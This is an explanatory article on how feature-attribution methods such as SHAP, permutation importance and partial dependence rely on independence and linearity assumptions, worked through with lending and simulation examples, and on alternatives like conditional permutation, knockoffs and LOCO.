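# Extrapolation, Feature Independence and Linearity in Feature Attribution: How the Assumptions Fail and What Can Replace Them

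## What feature attribution computes and what it must assume

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model by giving each of its inputs, called features, a score for its part in the model's behaviour. A model here is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and returns a number. For example, a lender's model might take an applicant's income, age and requested loan and return a risk score. A learning algorithm fits $f$ to training data, which for the lender is a table of past cases with known outcomes. The result is often a neural network or a collection of hundreds of decision trees, too large for anyone to understand by reading it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020), a short history of the field, lists uses of interpretation methods that include debugging a model, justifying its predictions and discovering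 something about the world.

Local attribution explains one prediction, such as why an applicant got a score of 84. Global attribution describes the model over a whole dataset, and many global scores measure how features affect its accuracy rather than its output. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one feature's column and records how much the model's error rises. A feature can strongly affect the output without affecting accuracy. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, showed this by training a boosted-tree model on 20 random features unrelated to the target. The training set was small and the model overfitted, so its predictions varied with the features. Average scores from SHAP, a method for explaining individual predictions, identified every feature the model used, while permutation importance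 on fresh test data identified all 20 as irrelevant.

### Removing a feature from a model

Scores of both kinds usually come from comparing the model with a feature to the model without it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods that work this way. Most models cannot run without a value for every feature, so a method that removes the applicant's income has to put another value in its place.

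The value function, $v(S)$, gives the output to use when only the features in a set $S$ are available. Some methods replace the missing features with zeros, and others use a fixed default, such as a grey pixel in an image or the feature's mean. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, also describes an older technique that needs no replacement values because it trains a new model for every subset of the features. With 20 features, that means training more than a million models, and the scores describe all of them together rather than the one model the user wanted to explain.

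Many methods for tabular data draw the missing values from a distribution and average the model's output over the draws. The choice of distribution matters a great deal. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice behind Shapley-based scores, and that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

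### Joint, marginal and conditional distributions

An imaginary lender has 100 past loans, each with two features, the loan amount and the monthly repayment. The lender requires terms of at least two years, so nobody repays a 10,000 euro loan at 900 euros a month.

| | Repayment 300 | Repayment 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan 10,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Loan 30,000 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

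The joint distribution is the share of loans in each of the four inner cells. The bottom row gives the marginal distribution of the repayment, which is calculated across all loan amounts. Half the customers pay 300 and half pay 900. The conditional distribution of the repayment, given the loan amount, comes from the row for that amount. Among loans of 10,000, every repayment is 300, while among loans of 30,000, one in six repayments is 300 and the rest are 900.

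Two features are independent when the conditional distribution of one equals its marginal distribution whatever value the other takes. Here the loan amount and the repayment are dependent, because a clerk who learns the loan amount also learns a lot about the repayment.

Features can be dependent without being correlated. Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is about 0.82 for these loans, measures only how closely two features follow a straight line. Households in a town might use a lot of electricity for heating on cold days, just as much for cooling on hot days, and little on mild days. If there are as many hot days as cold ones, the correlation between temperature and electricity use can be zero, even though temperature almost determines use. Independence implies zero correlation, as Molnar and colleagues point out, but zero correlation does not imply independence. In their example,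 a test based on Pearson's coefficient failed to detect the dependence between two highly dependent features, while the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects curved relationships, led them to reject independence. Small correlations are therefore weak evidence that features are independent.

Now suppose a method has to compute $v$ for the loan amount alone, for an applicant who wants 10,000 euros. Conditional replacement draws the missing repayment from the first row of the table and always gets 300. Marginal replacement draws it from the bottom row and gets 300 half the time and 900 the other half. Writing $x_S$ for the available values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing features, the two rules are

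$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

In general they agree only when the features are mutually independent, as Sarpong and Commey note.

When several features are missing, marginal replacement has two versions. A method can copy all the missing values from one past loan, which keeps them consistent with one another, or draw each value separately from its own column, which also breaks the links among the missing features. Covert and colleagues call the first version's distribution "joint marginal", while *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, uses "joint-marginal" for the second version. The analysts who took part in the audit rated the second version the clearest of the options, although it makes unrealistic combinations more common.

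### Off-distribution inputs and extrapolation

An off-distribution input lies in a region where the joint distribution has little or no mass. For example, a loan of 10,000 and a repayment of 900 are each ordinary values, but they never occur together. The model still returns a prediction for this input, but the prediction is an extrapolation, meaning that the training data do not constrain it.

Suppose the lender's model computes its risk score by adding the loan amount, in tens of thousands of euros, to the square of the monthly repayment, in hundreds. The three kinds of loan in the table then score 10, 12 and 84. A fourth kind, 10,000 euros repaid at 900 a month, would score 82, but nobody has ever taken out such a loan. A second model could give the same scores as the first for the three kinds in the table and 10 for the fourth. Both models would have the same error on the 100 past loans,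 so the data could not show which is right about the fourth kind.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that attribution methods can end up evaluating a model on combinations of features that don't occur in the training data, such as a pregnant man. If two features rise and fall together closely enough, no training example pairs a large value of one with a small value of the other, and the model's predictions for such pairs depend mostly on how the particular learning algorithm extrapolates.

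Extrapolation usually results from dependence between features, but Molnar and colleagues observe that it can also occur when a feature is independent of all the others. Some methods vary a feature along an evenly spaced grid. If the feature is skewed, with a few extreme values, many of the grid points fall in the gap between the bulk of the data and the outliers.

### The Shapley value

A value function supplies one number for every subset of the features, and there are $2^d$ subsets. The method still has to turn those numbers into $d$ scores. SHAP does it with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together:

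$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is the change in $v$ when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is the change in $v$ from adding feature $i$, averaged over all these orderings.

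For example, a model predicts a flat's monthly heating bill from floor area and outdoor temperature, two features that can reasonably be treated as independent. The predicted bill in euros is 60 plus 2 for every square metre minus 5 for every degree. The average flat has 70 square metres, and the average temperature is 8 degrees. For a flat of 90 square metres in a month at 2 degrees, the model predicts 230 euros.

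Because the features are independent and the model is linear, averaging over a missing feature gives the same result as putting in its mean. $v$ is 160 with neither feature available, 200 with the area alone, 190 with the temperature alone, and 230 with both. Adding the area first raises $v$ from 160 to 200, and adding it second raises $v$ from 190 to 230. The change is 40 in either order, so the area's Shapley value is 40. The same steps give a Shapley value of 30 for the temperature. The two values add up to 70, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

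Each score equals the feature's weight times its deviation from the mean (2 × 20 and −5 × −6). Lundberg and Lee state this as a general result for linear models with independent features. They print the model's constant, here 60, as the starting value, but this must be a slip, since the total would then be 130 instead of the prediction, 230. The starting value has to be the average prediction, 160. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) derives a matching result for linear models with independent Gaussian inputs, where each score depends on its own feature's deviation from the mean and not on any other feature's value.

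When the model is non-linear or the features are dependent, the order matters. There are many ways to average over orders or otherwise divide the total. Lundberg and Lee defend the Shapley value by proving that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only it meets three conditions. The scores and the starting value must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. But the proof takes the value function $v$ as given, so it does not establish what $v$ should be.

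### From a conditional expectation to a single input

Lundberg and Lee choose the conditional expectation as their value function and then simplify it, in four lines that they number 9 to 12. With $v(S)$ in place of their own symbol, the lines read

$$
\begin{aligned}
v(S) &= E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] && (9)\\
&= E_{X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] && (10)\\
&\approx E_{X_{\bar S}}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] && (11)\\
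&\approx f(x_S, E[X_{\bar S}]) && (12)
\end{aligned}
$$

Line 9 defines SHAP values, and line 10 writes out the average, in which the available features stay fixed and the missing ones vary as they do in cases that share those fixed values. Line 11 drops the requirement that the cases share those values, which is valid if the missing features are independent of the available ones. Line 12 moves the average inside the function, so the method evaluates the model once, with the missing features set to their means. This changes nothing for a linear model, because the average output of a linear function is its output at the average input. Lundberg and Lee call independence and linearity "two optional assumptions" that simplify the computation.

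Line 12 requires both feature independence and linearity. Linearity alone would allow a method to replace the missing features with their mean *given* the available ones, but not with their overall mean. For a loan of 10,000, the conditional mean repayment is 300, while the overall mean is 600.

The lender's risk score, which is non-linear, shows what each step does. The applicant wants 10,000 euros at 300 a month and scores 10.

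| Value function | Repayment put in when only the loan amount is available | $v$(no features) | $v$(loan amount) | Score for loan amount | Score for repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 9 and 10 | 300 | 47.2 | 10 | −18.8 | −18.4 |
| Line 11 | 300 or 900, equally often | 47.2 | 46 | −1.2 | −36 |
| Line 12 | 600 | 38.2 | 37 | −1.2 | −27 |

On lines 9 and 10, the method evaluates the model only at loans that exist. The order matters: the loan amount lowers the value by 37.2 if it comes first but by only 0.4 if it comes second, because a customer who pays 300 a month has probably taken a small loan. On line 11, half the weight in $v$(loan amount) falls on the loan of 10,000 at 900 a month, for which the formula happens to give 82. The second model returns 10 for that loan, so using it lowers $v$(loan amount) from 46 to 10 but leaves lines 9 and 10 unchanged.

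On line 12 the method evaluates the model at 10,000 euros with a monthly repayment of 600, an amount that no customer pays. The starting point, where both features are missing, is now also a fictitious loan, of 22,000 euros at 600 a month. Its score of 38.2 is lower than the average score of 47.2, so the two attributions add up to a smaller total. The applicant and the model are the same in every row of the table.

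Lundberg and Lee also match line 12 of the derivation to LIME, which fits a linear surrogate model near one input, and to DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through a neural network. The match to DeepLIFT holds only if its reference input is the mean.

The definition does not require these assumptions, but standard software makes the first one unless the user intervenes. Covert and colleagues report that line 11 is the default in SHAP's implementation, and some researchers have since argued that it is preferable to the conditional version. According to SHAP's documentation, most models cannot handle missing data, so SHAP's general-purpose explainer, Kernel SHAP, replaces a missing feature with the values it takes in a background dataset that the user supplies. The background can be the whole training set for small problems, but for larger ones the documentation suggests a single reference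 value or a summary of the data made by clustering.

The reason is that, for every set $S$, line 11 takes one model evaluation per background row, while line 12 takes only one. By default, Kernel SHAP samples 2,048 sets plus two per feature, so a single explanation with 20 features and 1,000 background rows takes about two million evaluations, compared with about two thousand for one reference row. A user who reduces the computation by using the mean as that row is computing line 12, even if the model is far from linear.

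## How permutation importance and partial dependence extrapolate

Marginal replacement is older than SHAP. In 2001 Leo Breiman published the random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training rows. He also introduced permutation importance to score the forest's features. In the same year Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. Both methods take little compute and work with any model. By September 2020 Breiman's paper had more than 60,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to a history of the field by Molnar and colleagues.

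### The rows each method creates

Let $x_i$ be row $i$ of the data, $y_i$ its true outcome and $L$ a measure of error such as the squared difference. Let $x_i^{\pi,j}$ be the same row after a shuffle $\pi$ has given it another row's value of feature $j$. Permutation importance is the average rise in error:

$$VI_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

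For partial dependence, let $x_i^{j \to t}$ be row $i$ with feature $j$ set to a chosen value $t$. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Alex Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, follows the prediction for one row as $t$ changes. Partial dependence is the average of these curves over all rows:

$$ICE_{i,j}(t) = f(x_i^{j \to t}), \qquad PD_j(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} ICE_{i,j}(t).$$

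The ICE curve keeps a row's other features fixed and sets feature $j$ to any value, whether or not that value is plausible given the others. Despite the word "conditional" in its name, it does not use a conditional distribution.

Even if the model's score exactly matched the true risk of each of the imaginary lender's 100 past loans, shuffling the repayments would give each of the 40 small loans a repayment of 900 euros a month half the time. On average, 20 of the 100 rows would then describe a loan of 10,000 euros repaid at 900 a month, which nobody has ever taken out. Partial dependence at a repayment of 900 creates more of these rows, because it sets every repayment to 900 and so turns all 40 small loans into fictitious ones.

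The lender's model scores a fictitious loan at 82. The alternative model from the earlier example gives every real loan the same score as the lender's model, but it scores this fictitious loan at 10.

| | Fictitious rows | Lender's model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance of repayment (squared error) | 20 of 100, on average | 2,592 | 1,555 |
| Partial dependence at a repayment of 900 | 40 of 100 | 83.2 | 54.4 |
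| ICE curve of a 10,000 euro loan at 900 | 1 of 1 | 82 | 10 |

At a repayment of 300, both models have a partial dependence of 11.2. Between 300 and 900, the plot therefore rises by 72 points for the lender's model and by about 43 for the alternative. For a small loan, the ICE curve rises steeply in one model and is flat in the other.

### A test with known coefficients

In 2007 Carolin Strobl and colleagues found that permutation importance in random forests favoured features that were correlated with others and features with many categories. They used the out-of-bag version of the score, which tests each tree on the training rows left out of that tree's sample. In 2010 Kristin Nicodemus and colleagues confirmed in a large simulation that out-of-bag scores overestimate the importance of correlated features. Hooker and Mentch, who later reviewed this work, believe they were the first to explain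 the pattern by extrapolation. The expanded journal version of their paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), recommends replacing tools like permutation importance with measures that require additional modelling.

Their main test uses data from a formula they wrote themselves, so that the right answer is known:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon.$$

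The noise $\varepsilon$ is small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which Hooker and Mentch link with a Gaussian copula. They draw two correlated normal variables and convert each into its percentile, which keeps both features uniform but makes them rise and fall together. The parameter $\rho$ sets how closely they do so.

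When $\rho = 0.9$, in 2,000 rows, the expected number with $x_1$ in its lowest fifth and $x_2$ in its highest fifth is less than 0.01. Shuffling either column raises the expected number to about 80.

Because all ten features have the same spread, their importance should increase with the size of their coefficients. Hooker and Mentch rank the features from least to most important, so the correct order is as follows.

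| Feature | Coefficient | Correct importance (squared error) | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 6 (tied for 4 to 8) |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |

They then trained random forests, neural networks with one layer of 20 hidden units, and linear models on repeated samples of 2,000 rows. With $\rho = 0$, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly, including the tie. With $\rho = 0.9$, the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and frequently above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The linear models kept the correct order.

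More data helps only when the correlation is weak. In a variant of the test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and tried sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. With few rows, even a modest correlation pushed $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. When the correlation was weak, this error disappeared as the sample grew, presumably because the corners filled up with real rows. When it was strong, the average rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell but never dropped below 5, although the correct value is 4 because $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_8$ now tie for places 3 to 5.

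### Why the linear model gives the right ranking

The linear models faced exactly the same impossible rows as the forests did. Theorem 1 in Hooker and Mentch's paper explains why this did no harm. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with estimated coefficients $\hat\beta_j$, the permutation importance on the training rows, averaged over all shuffles, is

$$E_\pi[VI_j] = 2\,s_j^2\,\hat\beta_j^2.$$

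Here $s_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$ in those rows. The formula contains the feature's coefficient and variance but no term for its relationship to the other features.

To prove this, let $e_i$ be the model's original error on row $i$. Shuffling changes the prediction by $\hat\beta_j$ times the difference between the feature's old and new values, so the new error is $e_i + \hat\beta_j(x_{ij} - x_{\pi(i)j})$. Squaring this and subtracting $e_i^2$ leaves two terms, one containing the product of $e_i$ and the change, and the other equal to the squared change. Averaged over all rows and shuffles, the first term is zero, because least squares makes the errors on the training data sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature. The average of the second term gives the formula. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives an importance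 of 2/12 per row, the 0.167 in the table.

Theorem 1 also shows that, in a linear model, the partial dependence curve and every ICE curve for feature $j$ are straight lines with slope $\hat\beta_j$.

A linear model also extrapolates, but it does so by applying the slope it learned where there is data to regions where there is none. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2026) makes the more general point that extrapolation is straightforward in parametric models, which assume a fixed form, and difficult in nonparametric ones. Here the true relationship happens to be linear, as the model assumes. If it were not linear in the corners without data, the model's predictions there would be wrong, but its importance scores would still describe its coefficients correctly.

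The theorem takes those coefficients as given, and correlation makes them harder to estimate. With 2,000 rows and so little noise, the standard error of the coefficient of $x_1$ is only about 0.02 even at $\rho = 0.9$. In a small, noisy dataset, the standard error could be large enough to change the ranking.

Hooker and Mentch conclude that the failure requires both correlated features and a flexible learning method. If the features are not correlated, shuffled rows are as likely as real ones, so the model does not have to extrapolate. A less flexible model may still have to extrapolate, but its form determines its predictions where there is little data. Shuffling gives the right ranking when applied to the true formula instead of a fitted model, so the error comes from the fitted model's predictions on the shuffled rows.

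Even both conditions together don't guarantee a failure. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the test with different software. At $\rho = 0.9$, the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was again inflated in their random forests, but in their neural networks it stayed close to its value in the independent case. The networks explained about 99% of the variation in fresh data, compared with 85% for the forests, and had evidently learned something close to the true sum, which also holds in the corners. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, found that when a model extrapolated fairly reliably, permutation importance gave nearly the same ranking as their own measure, which avoids extrapolation. The two diverged when the model extrapolated badly.

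An analyst with real data can't easily tell which case applies. Accuracy on held-out rows helps little, because those rows come from the same distribution as the training rows and leave the same regions of the feature space empty.

### What forests do in an empty corner

To show the mechanism, Hooker and Mentch reduced the problem to two features. The outcome is $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, so $x_2$ has no effect, but the same copula with $\rho = 0.9$ links it to $x_1$. They trained a forest on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times. With $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the data form a band along the diagonal, and the top left and bottom right corners are empty.

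A decision tree cuts the whole square into rectangles, called leaves, with a series of splits such as "$x_1$ below 0.4". Anywhere in a leaf, the tree predicts the mean outcome of the leaf's training rows. Since every leaf must contain at least one training row, the leaf over an empty corner has to stretch along one edge of the square until it reaches the band of data.

If a row has $x_1 = 0.1$, $x_2 = 0.1$ and an outcome near 0.1, and the shuffle changes its $x_2$ to 0.9, the row moves to the top left corner. The correct prediction is still 0.1, because $x_2$ has no effect. In some trees, the leaf covering that corner extends down the left edge to rows where both features are small, and the tree predicts about 0.1. In others, it extends along the top edge to rows where both features are large, and the tree predicts about 0.9. If three trees in ten are of the second kind, the forest predicts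 0.34, and the shuffle adds about 0.06 to the squared error, which makes $x_2$ appear to matter.

Some trees split on $x_2$ because it is a good substitute for $x_1$ in the training data. Forests also usually choose each split from a random subset of the features, so $x_2$ may be the only one of the two available at some splits.

Hooker and Mentch use the idea of potential nearest neighbours, the training rows that could share a leaf with a given point, to describe how ordinary points differ from corner points. For a point surrounded by data, these rows are all close by and have similar values. For a point in an empty corner, rows from almost anywhere in the band qualify, and they can be far away in both features. As a result, in Hooker and Mentch's plots of the average forest, the lines of equal prediction run vertically inside the band, as they should when only $x_1$ matters, but tilt towards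 the diagonal outside it.

This explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance, but in the ten-feature test $x_1$ and $x_2$ both matter, and both gained. Hooker and Mentch attribute this partly to how trees choose their splits. When the two features are strongly correlated, a one-unit change in either comes with a change of almost two units in the outcome. A split on either therefore reduces error more than a split on $x_3$, and the trees split on the pair more often. Forests also tend to underestimate a feature's effect near the ends of its range, where a leaf averages the most extreme rows with less extreme ones. The extra splits reduce this bias for $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not for $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, so part of the distortion in the ranking arises where there is data, before any shuffling.

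In small samples the inflation was strongest in the out-of-bag scores, and scoring each tree separately is a likely reason. Suppose half the trees assign the whole joint effect to $x_1$, giving it a slope of 2, and the other half assign it to $x_2$. The average over all trees has the correct slope of 1 for each feature. But squared error grows with the square of the slope, so the separate scores for $x_1$ are 4 times the correct value in half the trees and 0 in the rest, which averages to twice the correct value.

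### What neural networks do there

Neural networks have no leaves, and their errors look different from those of trees. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the same two-feature problem and compared their predictions across the square. The predictions were similar along the band but differed more and more away from it, because each network had learned a function that fitted the data and had an arbitrary shape elsewhere. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the cause is similar to what happens with high-degree polynomials, which can follow a set of points closely and then swing wildly beyond them.

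Disagreement of this kind raises importance scores even when the networks are right on average, because a prediction that is too low raises the squared error just as much as one that is too high. If the predictions in a corner scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.3, the scatter adds 0.09 to the expected squared error of a shuffled row there, and this increase is included in the feature's permutation importance.

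Extrapolation also distorts the plots. In the two-feature problem, the ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there was data but could depart far from it elsewhere. The forests' curves made $x_2$ appear to have an effect. The networks' curves varied greatly between training runs, so an analyst who trains a single network might see almost any shape at the ends of the curves.

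Hooker and Mentch mark the part of each ICE curve that is consistent with the row's other features, so a reader can discount the rest. Averaging only the marked parts would not fix partial dependence, because it would mix up the features' effects. Rows in which a large $x_2$ is consistent with the other features also have a large $x_1$, so the averaged line for $x_2$ would rise even though $x_2$ has no effect. Marking the curves also requires one feature's distribution given the others. Hooker and Mentch knew this distribution because they chose it, but analysts of real data have to estimate it.

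### Two real datasets

The Boston Housing data describe 506 areas by 13 features, and the target is the value of homes in each area. Borgonovo and colleagues trained several models on these data. The most accurate, a linear regression that also contained the products of pairs of features, explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. This model is linear in its coefficients but not in its features, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it.

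Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, gave it an importance of about 220, the highest of any feature. The variance of house values in this dataset is only about 84. If the error is squared error, as in most of the paper's formulas, shuffling ZN made the model far worse than predicting the average value for every house. Restricting the shuffle to values of ZN that were plausible given the other features reduced its importance to 0.72, and two other features then ranked highest.

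The random forest on the same data was much less affected, although forests did worst in the ten-feature test. A forest's prediction is an average of training outcomes, so unlike a product of two features, it stays within the range of those outcomes for any input.

Restricting the shuffle lowers the scores of correlated features even when no fitted model extrapolates badly, so a gap between the free and restricted scores doesn't prove bad extrapolation. In the ten-feature test, the importance of $x_1$ under the true formula, which involves no fitted model, falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the shuffle preserves its link to $x_2$. For ZN, the evidence for extrapolation is instead the size of the free score and the long tail of extreme predictions that Borgonovo and colleagues found for the shuffled rows.

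The same caution applies to Hooker and Mentch's own real-data example, the hourly records of a bike-sharing scheme. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features, then ranked the features in two ways. The first was the standard out-of-bag permutation importance. The second was the loss of accuracy after they shuffled a feature's column and trained a new forest on the shuffled data, so that no forest had to predict for rows unlike its training data.

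Many features ranked similarly under both methods, but temperature seemed important in the out-of-bag scores and quite unimportant after relearning. An analyst choosing features by their out-of-bag scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher after relearning. The dataset also records the perceived temperature, the season and the month, which give a retrained forest much of the same information. Some of temperature's drop may therefore come from these substitutes, and nobody can tell how much comes from extrapolation without a known formula for bike rentals.

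### Telling extrapolation apart from dependence

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) measures extrapolation directly. For each shuffled row, it finds the leaf the row falls into in every tree and calculates the row's average distance to the training rows there. Some distance is normal even for an independent feature, so it adds a column of random numbers before training and uses the distances from shuffling that column as a baseline. A statistical test then shows whether shuffling a real feature puts rows further from the training rows in their leaves than shuffling the random column does.

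In simulated data with two correlated features and six independent ones, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the correlated pair, while the median for the independent features was well above 0.5. In another simulation, two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Their correlation is zero, but each pair of values lies on a circle. Shuffling moves pairs off the circle and can produce a row with both values near 1, which is impossible for any angle. For these two features, permutation importance was again much higher than conditional permutation importance, which keeps the shuffled values consistent with the other features.

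Dependence can also be too weak to affect the scores much. Foote and Krizanc simulated two groups of features, one with a correlation of 0.75 and the other with 0.25. The test clearly flagged the first group. For the second, most p-values were above 0.3 and the scores were barely inflated. However, as the number of features in a dataset grows, all distances become similar and the test gradually loses the ability to detect the dependent features.

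An evenly spaced grid over a skewed feature can cause extrapolation even when the features are independent. Suppose 99 applicants earn between 20,000 and 100,000 euros and one earns 1,020,000. A grid of 21 points across this range has steps of 50,000, so only two points fall within the range of the 99 applicants and one falls on the outlier. The other 18 lie between 100,000 and 1,020,000, so most of the partial dependence plot shows predictions for incomes that nobody in the data has.

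Shuffling avoids this problem because it only uses values that occur in the column. A grid based on quantiles also avoids it, since 20 of the 21 points would fall among the ordinary incomes. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend quantiles or randomly sampled values, and note that many software packages use the evenly spaced grid by default. If the features are dependent, though, quantiles and sampled values still produce impossible combinations. Molnar and colleagues add that extrapolation can be the right choice for someone who wants to know how sensitive the model is to a feature outside the data, for example before using the model on a new kind of customer. For that purpose, the forest's tilted predictions in the empty corners are part of the answer.

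## Importance measures that keep the dependence between features

Permutation importance needs only a fitted model and a shuffled column. Measures that avoid the impossible rows created by shuffling need more, usually a model of how the features depend on one another or a new predictive model for every feature. Most of them also measure something different from permutation importance, because they give a feature a low score if other features can replace it, even when the model relies on it heavily.

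### Shuffling among similar rows

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) attributes the inflated importance scores of correlated features partly to how trees choose their splits and partly to shuffling a feature without regard to the others. Its remedy, conditional permutation, changes only the shuffling.

To score a feature, the procedure picks the other features strongly associated with it, divides the rows into bins at the points where the tree splits those features, and shuffles the scored feature within each bin. Zhu and Apley point out that when many features are correlated with the shuffled one, the bins have to be wide to contain enough rows, and shuffling within wide bins can again produce implausible combinations of feature values.

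For the imaginary lender, the bins are the two loan amounts. All 40 small loans have a repayment of 300, so shuffling repayments among them changes nothing. Among the 60 large loans, about 17 rows switch between 300 and 900 on average, and each switch adds 72², or 5,184, to the squared error. The conditional importance of the repayment is therefore 864. The lender's model and the alternative model now get the same score, because they disagree only about a loan that nobody has taken out.

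Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, made the threshold for picking associated features adjustable. With a high threshold, the procedure conditions on few features and the score is close to ordinary permutation importance. Lowering the threshold brings the score closer to a regression coefficient, which describes a feature's effect with the others held fixed. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, a letter about random forest vocabulary, notes that a high score for a feature with no effect of its own "is not outright wrong", because there is more than one concept of importance, but can surprise people used to regression coefficients.

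Models other than forests have no split points to supply the bins, so a separate sampler must generate plausible values. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) describe several in *xplainfi*. The simplest is fast, but it assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution and works only for numeric features. Conditional inference trees, which use statistical tests to group similar rows, can also handle categorical features. Adversarial random forests can too, but they take more time and memory. They learn to tell real rows from synthetic ones, then generate new rows. The analyst can also choose which other features to condition on. Conditioning on none gives ordinary permutation importance, and conditioning on all of them gives the conditional version.

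### Knockoffs

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to select features while limiting the expected share of false discoveries. In a later version, an algorithm generates the knockoffs from the features, without using the outcome, so that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged. A row with one value replaced by its knockoff is therefore as plausible as a real row.

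This condition is stricter than the one for conditional permutation, which needs a plausible replacement for only one feature at a time, but a single set of knockoffs works for every feature. In 2021, David Watson and Marvin Wright used knockoffs to build a significance test called conditional predictive impact. The test replaces a feature with its knockoff in the test rows, records the change in the model's loss for each row, and checks whether the average change is significantly above zero.

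Burk and colleagues demonstrate the test on simulated data in which the outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$ plus noise. The feature $x_2$ has no effect but is correlated with $x_1$ at 0.8, and $x_4$ is pure noise. In a random forest, the importance of $x_2$ was 0.152 under the free shuffle but 0.004 with knockoffs, and the test found no significant effect (p = 0.11). The importance of $x_1$ also fell, from 6.67 to 3.06, while that of the independent $x_3$ hardly changed.

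### Retraining without the feature

LOCO, short for leave one covariate out, removes the feature from the data and trains a second model, $f_{-j}$, on the rest:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = E\bigl[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr] - E\bigl[L(Y, f(X))\bigr].$$

Neither model has to predict for a row with an impossible combination of feature values. However, the method requires training a new model for each feature, or several per feature if training is random enough that the score varies between runs.

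If the lender drops repayment from the model, the best prediction is the average score for each loan amount, which is 10 for the small loans and 72 for the large ones. The average squared error rises from 0 to 432, so the LOCO score for repayment is 432.

Dropping a column can also change how the algorithm learns. When Burk and colleagues applied LOCO to their simulated data, the pure noise feature $x_4$ got a score of only 0.004 but a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³³ after correction for multiple tests. The likely cause is a default setting in their forest software, which considers a random subset of the features at each split. The size of the subset is the square root of the number of features, rounded down, so the full forest considers two features out of four, while each reduced forest considers only one out of three, which is probably a worse setting.

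Permute-and-relearn, the method behind the second bike-sharing ranking, shuffles the column before training the second model. The new model learns to ignore the shuffled column but has the same number of features as the first. Mentch and Hooker chose this design in 2016 to make the two models' predictions statistically comparable. Condition-and-relearn instead replaces the column with values that are plausible given the other features, then retrains. With enough data, both methods would also give the lender's repayment a score of 432.

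| Measure | Additional modelling | Score of the lender's repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | None | 2,592 or 1,555, depending on the model |
| Conditional permutation | Distribution of each feature given the others | 864 |
| LOCO | One new model per feature | 432 |
| Permute-and-relearn | One new model per feature | 432 |
| Condition-and-relearn | Both | 432 |

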